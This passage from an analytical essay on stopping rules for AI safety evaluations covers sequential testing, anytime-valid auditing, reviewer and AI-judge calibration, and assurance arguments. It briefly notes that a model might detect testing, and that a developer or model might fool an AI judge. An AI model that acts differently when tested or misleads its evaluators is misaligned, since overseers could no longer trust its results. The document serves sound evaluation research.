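Suppose tests are perfect, and the evaluator wants to accept the review if 2% of cleared systems are unsafe and reject it if 10% are, with at most about a 5% risk of either mistake. The evaluator starts with a score of 1 and tests cleared systems in random order. An unsafe system is five times as likely if the rate is 10% as if it is 2%, so each one multiplies the score by 5. A safe system is slightly less likely if the rate is 10%, so each one multiplies the score by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. The evaluator rejects the review if the score reaches 19 and accepts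 it if the score falls to 1/19. These limits come from the 5% error risks, since 0.95/0.05 = 19.

If the first two systems are both unsafe, the score is 25 and the evaluator can stop. If all the systems are safe, the evaluator can stop after 35. If one is unsafe and the rest are safe, the evaluator can stop after 55. Fixing the sample size in advance would require 89 tests for the same error risks, while Wald's method requires about 50 on average if the true rate is 2%. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other method with the same error risks requires fewer tests on average when one of the two hypotheses is true. If the true rate is between the two hypothesized rates, such as 5%, sampling can take longer.

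Stopping early is safe only with a method designed for it. A researcher who repeats an ordinary significance test after each observation, and stops at the first significant result, will eventually get one even if there is no real effect.

### Adaptive testing of a single system

People who test a chatbot rarely draw their requests at random. They follow up odd answers, change tactics and stop when they are satisfied, which breaks the assumptions of most statistical methods. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) developed a method that allows auditors to work this way. Its limit on the error rate is "anytime-valid", meaning that it holds whenever the auditor stops.

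A failure mode here is a sufficiently large group of requests on which the system's average score falls below a chosen threshold. An audit tests the hypothesis that the system has no failure modes against the hypothesis that the auditor's strategy will find one within a set number of observations.

The auditor tests the hypothesis that there are no failure modes by, in effect, betting against it. Suppose the bank's chatbot is supposed to refuse at least 90% of hacking requests in every large group. The auditor suspects that it refuses only 70% of those in Portuguese, and starts with a stake of 1. Each time the chatbot helps with a Portuguese request, the auditor multiplies the stake by 3, because a failure has a 30% chance if the suspicion is right and a 10% chance if the chatbot just meets the standard. Each refusal multiplies the stake by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the chatbot helps in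 six of 20 attempts, the stake grows to about 21.6.

The auditor can declare a failure once the stake reaches 20. If the chatbot met the standard in every large group, no betting strategy would make a profit on average, and the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 would be at most 1 in 20. This holds however the auditor chooses the requests and whenever the auditor stops.

Passing a system takes longer. Zhou and colleagues proved that no anytime-valid method can do better than chance at passing a system before the auditor has used up the budget. Wald's method allows an early pass because the evaluator draws every system in the same way, so clean results are evidence about the systems still to come. Clean results in English are much weaker evidence about an auditor's next attempt, because the auditor might switch to Portuguese and find a failure.

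The value of a pass also depends on the auditor. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated an AI system that answered science questions and made it worse at chemistry. Auditors using a fixed sampling plan often passed the flawed system. An automated auditor that learned from earlier answers found the problem more often, and one that was given the flaw's location needed only about 15 to 25 observations. A pass is evidence that the whole system is robust only if the auditor would eventually find any existing failure mode.

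The method is limited for safety testing because a failure mode in the experiments had to cover at least 5% of requests, while a dangerous behaviour might appear in one request in a million. The auditors were also programs. Finally, the method assumes that the system's answers to similar requests do not change during the audit, which may not hold for a model that detects it is being tested.

The rule against early passes also limits how much time evaluators can save on cleared systems. Suppose a full test takes 20 working days, but testers who find a danger do so after five days on average and then stop. In the example with 1,000 systems, testers would find a danger in about 22% of the escalated systems, so testing each one would take 16.6 days on average. They would find a danger in only about 3% of the cleared systems, so testing each of those would take 19.5 days on average.

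## Whether an evaluator's confidence is a good reason to stop

Asking reviewers how confident they are is much quicker than measuring how often they are wrong, which takes many cases and tests. A reviewer who has spent two days on the file for the bank's chatbot might say, "I'm 95% confident that it gives no meaningful help with cyberattacks," and recommend closing the case. The evaluator then has to decide how much to rely on that stated confidence.

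### Three things called confidence

A reviewer who claims to be confident may be describing a feeling of certainty, stating a probability, or reporting how much assurance the work provides. Other people can't check the feeling, but they can check stated probabilities over many cases by counting how often claims rated at 95% prove true. Assurance depends on the procedure, so four weeks of attacks by skilled outsiders provide more of it than an afternoon of reading, even if the person reading feels more certain.

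How certain a reviewer feels, the confidence they state, and the confidence their work justifies can differ widely in the same case. A reviewer may feel certain because the file resembles 20 others that caused no trouble, say "95%" because colleagues use that figure for a clearance, and have done work that justifies only 70%.

Stating confidence as a number at least makes clear what somebody means. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recall that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. But numbers can also hide doubts. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had serious concerns about how the space shuttle's O-ring seals would perform in the cold, while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that did not reflect those concerns.

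It also matters what a confidence figure refers to. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a safety claim to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun and such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, people can be 95% confident in the forecast. Similarly, a reviewer can be 95% confident in a developer's argument that a risk is small.

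The other 5% may contain most of the danger. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk, *R*:

*R* = *P* × *R*₁ + (1 − *P*) × *R*₂

Here *P* is the confidence that the safety argument is correct, *R*₁ is the risk if it is correct, and *R*₂ is the risk without it. Suppose the chatbot's supplier argues that the yearly chance of the chatbot contributing to a serious attack is 1 in 10,000. Without this argument, a reasonable estimate would be 1 in 20. If an evaluator is 95% confident in the argument, the overall risk is about 1 in 385. That is 26 times the supplier's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

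### The argument for trusting a confident expert

An experienced reviewer may notice that a test's questions were too easy for its purpose, or that an engineer's reply was evasive. A checklist can't show either, though it can record whether a test report includes the prompts and the model version. Rules also contain words such as "adequate" and "material", which somebody has to interpret. If evaluators need expert judgement anyway, and a good expert has already weighed everything in the file, that expert's confidence seems to be the best available sign that more evidence would not change the verdict.

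Experts may also know relevant things that are not in the file, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's evidence on automated research. A rule based only on Anthropic's report would have left out METR's own test results and the months of public use.

The argument is a good one if four conditions hold:

1. The expert is well calibrated on cases of this kind.
2. The expert knows what the file leaves out.
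3. The expert has no stake in the answer.
4. The remaining chance of error is small enough for the harm at stake.

People often overlook the fourth condition. A perfectly calibrated reviewer who is 95% confident will still be wrong in one case out of 20. That may be acceptable for a tool that sorts letters, but not for a model that might help somebody make a pathogen.

### What miscalibration costs

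Suppose a reviewer clears 100 systems at 95% confidence. If the reviewer is well calibrated, about five of the clearances will be wrong. If only 80% of the clearances are right, about 20 will be wrong, four times as many as the reviewer's stated confidence implies.

An error of this size can reverse the decision to stop. If testers would catch 80% of the dangers that the reviewer missed, and false alarms did no harm, testing a cleared system would be worthwhile at an error rate of 5% only if missing a danger were more than 25 times as bad as having to run a test. At an error rate of 20%, the threshold falls to about six times. An evaluator who thinks a miss is 15 times as bad as a test would therefore stop if they trusted the stated 95%, even though the actual error rate justifies testing.

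A reviewer whose confidence is accurate on average can still be overconfident about some kinds of system. Of the 100 systems, 90 might be simple office tools that the reviewer judged correctly, and ten might be frontier models that the reviewer got wrong half the time. The reviewer would be right in 95 cases out of 100, as claimed, but in only half of the cases where a mistake does the most harm. An evaluator therefore needs separate accuracy records for different kinds of claim and system.

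Such records grow slowly. A reviewer who is wrong 20% of the time has about an 11% chance of a perfect record after ten cases, and a 38% chance of at most one mistake. Random tests of cleared cases would add to the record, but few reviewers of frontier models will see enough results in a year to learn how far to trust their own judgment.

Weather forecasters are known for good calibration when they state the chance of rain, and they learn the result within a day or so. Psychologists have found that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less so on easy ones. This evidence doesn't show exactly how much a reviewer of AI systems should adjust their confidence, but it is a reason for caution, because the cases that reach an expert are often hard and the expert may wait years to learn whether they were right.

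### How well AI judges know their own limits

Calibration is easier to measure in AI judges, language models that assess other models' output. Evaluators already use AI to help read large collections of transcripts, so it matters whether a judge's confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) gave AI judges pairs of answers and asked which one people would prefer. On a set of answers from chat assistants, GPT-4-turbo matched the human choice 72% of the time. When asked for its confidence as a number, it gave figures that differed from its accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its stated confidence averaged about 94%. The gap was 31 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and 41 for Mistral-7B, a small model.

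The stated confidence figures were also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. In a randomly chosen pair of GPT-4-turbo judgements, one correct and one incorrect, the correct one had the higher confidence only 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Subtracting 22 points from every figure would correct the average, but the evaluator still would not know which judgements to doubt.

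These models are old by 2026 standards, and newer judges may do better. But the results show that a model can be good at a task and still be poor at recognizing its own errors. Jung and colleagues point out that GPT-4-turbo was about as accurate as an average human annotator but was still overconfident.

### Calculating confidence from the parts of an argument

An evaluator could ask experts how sure they are of each step in a safety argument and calculate overall confidence from their answers, instead of asking for one overall number. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA report, examined 12 techniques for doing this. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each technique's own example, then changed the example to see whether the technique would produce an implausible result. They found that nine of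 the 12 did. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and one had an example that was not suitable for the exercise.

One technique assessed the claim "system S is safe" from evidence that engineers had eliminated the known hazards. With 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete, the technique gave 89.5% confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the confidence in the list to 0.1%, the result was still 86.4%, although a list that is almost certainly incomplete gives very little reason to think the system is safe.

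With another technique, good evidence about some hazards could hide bad evidence about others. For an argument about 21 hazards, the technique scored the evidence's support for the safety claim at 0.80 out of 1. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence about one hazard with clearly inadequate evidence, the score fell only to 0.77, and the technique still rated the argument as acceptable. They then described 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score fell to 0.08. An engineer could therefore raise or lower the score by choosing how finely to divide the list of hazards.

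Only two of the 12 techniques had any empirical support beyond examples. In an experiment on one of them, 31 master's students judged steps in arguments on a five-point scale. When the same student judged the same step twice, the two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point, depending on the kind of argument. The support for the other was a survey of 21 safety experts. Thirteen agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but nobody tested whether it does.

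Graydon and Holloway concluded that evaluators had no plausible justification for relying on any of these techniques to decide whether to put a critical system into use. They suggested that researchers could make a better case for a technique by showing that different people get similar results when they apply it to the same argument, that different acceptable arguments about the same system also get similar results, and that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. A technique that always reports "medium confidence" would be repeatable, so repeatability alone is not enough.

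The same difficulty appears in work on AI. Barrett and colleagues applied two simple calculations to a seven-part argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, which is close to the claim about the bank's chatbot. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reviewer would have to be 99.3% confident in each part. If the reviewer were 95% confident in each part and the parts were independent, confidence in the conclusion would be only 70%. The result therefore depends on experts telling a 99.3% chance from a 95% chance, which they probably cannot do by judgement alone.

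Barrett and colleagues caution that this applies to arguments in which every part has to be true, not to those with several independent lines of support. They also tried a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert opinions, in which language models gave the estimates instead of human experts. This makes the process easier to repeat and inspect, but the overconfidence of AI judges is a reason to check the estimates against real results before relying on them.

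Bloomfield and Rushby have since stopped recommending those two calculations for general use, because they nearly always produce a very low figure for a large argument and barely reflect how its parts fit together. In their newer method, reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound and search for defeaters. They calculate confidence only after that, using different formulas for parts that cover separate dangers and parts that support the same conclusion in different ways.

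Bloomfield and Rushby say this avoids the absurd results, because reviewers would reject an argument with a hopeless list of hazards before any calculation. With 85% confidence in the list and 90% in the rest, the new method gives 0.85 × 0.90, or 76.5%, which is much more sensible than 89.5%. The reply answers the examples, but it also shows that the method depends heavily on the reviewers' initial check. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the numbers as subjective judgements and the calculation as a supplement.

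Researchers continue to propose new techniques. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes a way to carry belief, disbelief and uncertainty through a whole argument, and illustrates it with a simple example. An example can show that a method is workable, but researchers would need the kinds of evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for to show that its results are trustworthy.

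### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

A confident belief can also shape the evidence meant to test it. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers and officials had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod in the preceding years.

The British government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, to investigate. In the Nimrod Review, published in 2009, he concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Instead, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and preparing the safety case became largely a paperwork exercise.

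Thirty years of flying gave them some reason for confidence, but it was weak evidence about a rare combination of a fuel leak and a hot pipe. The greater harm was that their confidence weakened the search. People who expect to find nothing look less hard, and the thin file they produce then seems to confirm what they expected.

The second and third conditions for trusting an expert therefore affect each other. An evaluator with a stake in clearing a system, such as the hope of more work from the developer, has a reason not to ask what is missing. Independence helps, but Haddon-Cave also criticised the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case. An outsider who shares the developer's assumption may search no harder than the developer did.

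### Setting the threshold from past cases

*Trust or Escalate* offers a much better way to use confidence than taking it at face value. An evaluator first collects cases to which people have already given the answer, and uses them to find out how high a judge's confidence must be before its verdicts are reliable enough. The method works in five steps:

1. The evaluator chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and an acceptable risk of missing that target, such as 10%.
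2. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence score for each of about 500 labelled cases.
3. Starting with a very high confidence threshold, the evaluator counts how often the judge disagrees with people in the cases above the threshold.
4. The evaluator calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, to allow for luck, and keeps lowering the threshold until the limit would exceed 10%.
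5. On new cases, the evaluator accepts verdicts above the final threshold and escalates the rest.

The allowance for luck can change whether a threshold passes. Suppose 100 labelled cases are above a threshold and the judge disagrees with people in eight. The observed rate of 8% meets the target, but the upper limit after allowing for luck is about 13%, so the evaluator cannot use that threshold. With five disagreements, the limit would be about 9%, and the threshold would pass.

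Jung and colleagues also improved the confidence score. They showed the judge examples of choices by five different annotators, real or simulated, asked it to predict the answer each time, and averaged the results. If the predictions conflict, the confidence is low. For GPT-4-turbo, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 22 points to under 10.

The judges worked in tiers. Mistral-7B went first, GPT-3.5-turbo took the cases in which Mistral-7B was not confident enough, and GPT-4-turbo took what was left. If GPT-4-turbo was not confident enough either, the system gave no verdict. The researchers repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different random divisions of the data. The table shows how often each approach reached its target:

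| How the evaluator uses confidence | Summaries (target: 90% agreement) | Chat answers (target: 85% agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes GPT-4-turbo's confidence at face value | 42.0% of runs | 0.1% of runs |
| Sets GPT-4-turbo's threshold from labelled cases, without allowing for luck | 47.5% | 54.4% |
| Uses the full method with three judges | 90.8% | 91.0% |

The full method reached its target in just over 90% of runs, as the theory predicts for a 10% risk of failure. It did so by leaving many cases undecided, giving a verdict on 56% of the summaries and 63% of the chat answers. For the chat answers, GPT-4-turbo gave fewer than one in five of those verdicts, and cheaper judges gave the rest.

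Confidence can therefore be a good reason to stop if somebody has measured how often evaluators with that level of confidence are right on similar cases. The reviewer of the bank's chatbot has no such measurement to support the figure of 95%.

### Why the guarantee does not extend to new kinds of case

The mathematics is valid only if the labelled cases and the new cases are drawn at random from the same population. A threshold that worked on customer-service chatbots may be much too low for agents that run laboratory equipment.

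Jung and colleagues tested one departure from this assumption by setting the threshold on answers from some chat models and applying it to answers from others. The method still reached its target in more than 90% of runs, though for the 85% target it could decide only 55% of the cases. This is encouraging, but the questions still came from the same collection, and nobody was trying to fool the judge, as a developer or a model that recognises tests might. Such attempts could change the link between confidence and accuracy that the threshold depends on.

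Another difficulty is deciding what counts as a correct label. Jung and colleagues wanted to predict what people prefer, so people's choices were correct by definition. In one example, somebody asked who Nikola Tesla was. One assistant replied, in effect, that Tesla was a great electrical engineer, and the other gave a longer answer that called Tesla "she" throughout. All the human annotators preferred the longer answer, as did the AI judge, which counted as a success in the study. An evaluator who needs to know whether a model is dangerous cannot use human agreement in the same way, because people can all miss the same problem. The labels would have to come from deep tests, which have errors of their own.

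Dangerous frontier models are also too rare to provide enough labelled cases. To show with the same 10% risk that no more than 1% of confident clearances are false, an evaluator would need at least 230 labelled cases above the threshold with no mistakes. The guarantee would also apply only to the average, and a 1% rate would not be reassuring if the few mistakes were all in cases about biological weapons.

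The method suits a narrower job inside a review. Suppose the chatbot's testers have recorded 20,000 replies to hacking requests, and the reviewer wants to know how many gave real help. People could label 500 replies chosen at random, and an AI judge could then sort those of the remaining replies it is confident about. Here the labelled replies do come from the same source as the rest. The reviewer would still have to look separately for very rare replies, since 95% agreement on 20,000 replies allows for 1,000 mistakes.

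### Stopping when no credible doubt remains

Other stopping rules don't depend on how sure the evaluator feels. The strictest comes from Assurance 2.0, the method that the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case used. Bloomfield and Rushby call a conclusion "indefeasible" if no credible new information would change it. To reach that point, reviewers have to answer every defeater (a reason to doubt the conclusion) or show that any they leave open pose a negligible risk.

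The stricter rule can give a different result from a probability threshold. Suppose the reviewer of the chatbot is 95% confident but knows that nobody has tried requests in Portuguese. The reviewer could stop under a 95% threshold but has to continue under the stricter rule, because success in Portuguese is a credible possibility that would overturn the conclusion. Twenty clean tests in English cannot make up for the untested language, although they could in the calculation with 21 hazards.

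The external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case followed this rule. They reported no numerical scores for the evidence and did not assess confidence in the main claim while serious defeaters remained. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* explains that assessing confidence is usually most valuable once reviewers have shown that the argument is sound.

An evaluator still has to judge what counts as "credible" or "negligible", and when the search for doubts has gone on long enough. For example, an evaluator might dismiss the Portuguese problem as not credible because the model was mostly trained on English, and might be right or wrong. The people who thought the Nimrod was safe anyway could have said sincerely that they had no credible doubts. A lack of doubts is good evidence after a hard search but very weak evidence if nobody looked, and the evaluator's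 file may end with the same sentence in either case.

The rule therefore needs requirements for the search itself. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company try to break the safety case. The DeepMind reviewers recommend that each reviewer decide which parts are weakest before seeing the developer's opinion, so that the developer does not set the limits of the discussion.

The rule could also make it impossible to stop if applied strictly. A general-purpose model can respond to more requests than anyone could try, so a critic can always suggest another one. Bloomfield and Rushby accept less demanding evidence for systems that pose less risk, as long as the argument remains logically sound. For the bank's chatbot, the evaluator could agree on a list of attack methods and languages that the evidence has to cover. The evaluator could then treat a further suggestion as credible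 only if somebody gives a reason to think it would succeed where the others failed.

### Naming the work instead of the feeling

Financial auditors describe their conclusions according to how much work supports them. An audit of a company's accounts gives "reasonable assurance", which is high but not certain. The auditor checks records, may confirm balances with banks, and states an opinion that the accounts are fair. A review gives "limited assurance". The accountant mainly asks questions and looks for figures that do not make sense, then reports finding nothing to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong.

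A document review of an AI system is closer to the second kind. A reviewer who has only read the chatbot's file could write, "We found nothing in these records to suggest that the claim is false." A bank manager is much less likely to mistake that sentence for a test result than the words "95% confident".

International standards for limited assurance also require accountants to do more work if they come to believe that the accounts may be materially wrong, and to continue until they can reach a conclusion. A specific concern is enough to trigger this requirement, even if the accountant is confident about everything else. But accountants still have to judge which errors are material and how much evidence is enough. They can draw on long experience of errors in accounts, while reviewers of frontier models have only a few years of cases.

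Brundage and colleagues propose something similar with their four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system, while at the higher levels they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation. They recommend that all frontier developers start at level 1 and that the most advanced ones soon reach level 2, which requires more private information and less reliance on the company's statements. At level 4, auditors could rule out deception by the company about anything important. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

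Brundage and colleagues describe level 1, the lowest level, as the peak of current practice. The best outside assessments today already combine reading with tests, so a review of documents alone would probably not reach even that level. Document reviews can still be useful as a first tier, but a clearance from one should not carry the same label as a clearance from an audit that included tests.

The levels indicate how far readers can rely on an auditor's findings, whatever those findings are. A level 2 audit could conclude that a claim is false, or that the evidence doesn't settle it. Somebody also has to choose the level for each case, which Brundage and colleagues acknowledge is complex. They want auditors to be free to choose their methods and to change the scope when problems appear. A company that feels sure its product is harmless will naturally argue for level 1, so its confidence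 can affect the result before the audit begins.

### If every rule needs judgement

Each of these rules still depends on judgement, so a defender of expert confidence could say that evaluators might as well trust that confidence openly. On this view, the rules only add work and hide the fact that the decision rests on an opinion.

But some expert judgements are easier to check than others. It may take years to learn whether a chatbot is safe, while a colleague can check the logs the same day to see whether the testers tried any language except English. A good rule replaces some of the broad judgement with narrow ones that other people can check, and shows which judgements remain. If the reviewer dismissed the Portuguese problem, the file will contain a reason that a later reader can dispute, which a bare figure of "95%" would not provide.

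The objection is still partly right, because dividing a question into small parts can hide something an experienced person would notice about the whole. Each of the developer's answers might be acceptable by itself, while together they suggest that someone is avoiding a subject. An evaluator who ignored the reviewer's unease because every item on the checklist was satisfied would lose information.

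### What confidence is good for

This suggests treating low and high confidence differently. If a reviewer feels unsure even though the file meets every criterion, the evaluator can escalate to testing. If the file fails a criterion, the reviewer's certainty should not count as a reason to skip testing. Mistaken certainty can let a dangerous system through, which is worse than running an unnecessary test because of mistaken doubt.

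*Trust or Escalate* gives some support for using low confidence as a warning. In the chat experiment, people agreed with one another less often on the cases that the AI judges declined to decide (82%) than on those the judges decided (90%), so the judges were less confident on cases that were also harder for people. Bloomfield and Rushby also want reviewers to investigate claims that pass the logical check but leave them less confident than the rest. Before asking for a full test, the reviewer should try to state the doubt as a defeater that the next team can investigate, such as "All the failed attacks came from one tester." If the reviewer can't, a second person could read the file without knowing the reviewer's opinion.

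Disagreement between reviewers is useful in the same way. Suppose three people read the chatbot's file separately and put the chance that the claim is true at 95%, 92% and 60%. The average of 82% hides the most interesting result, which is the third reader's disagreement. That reader may have noticed something the others missed, or may have misunderstood a table, and a short conversation could show which.

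Confidence can also help a team decide what to investigate first after a case has escalated. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by how likely they are to be correct, how much they would damage the argument, and how much effort they would take to settle. These estimates may be rough, but an error usually means that the team investigates defeaters in a poor order, which does much less harm than wrongly closing a case.

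Evaluators should still ask reviewers for a probability with every clearance, even though it does not decide whether testing is needed. Without a record of these probabilities, nobody can check whether a reviewer is well calibrated. Reviewers should write them down before any test, and separately for each kind of claim.

An evaluator can use the same records to check whether a reviewer's doubts are worth acting on. In the earlier example with 1,000 systems, the reviewers cleared 750, of which 30 were unsafe. Suppose the reviewers were unsure about 80 of those 750, and the evaluator sends those 80 to the testers. If the doubts are unrelated to whether a system is unsafe, about three of the 80 will be unsafe, the same share as among all the cleared systems. If ten are unsafe, testers who catch 80% of dangers will find eight, or one for every ten tests, compared with one for every 31 if they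 tested all the cleared systems. The evaluator would then have good reason to keep sending systems for testing when a reviewer is unsure, and could stop if the tests kept finding nothing.
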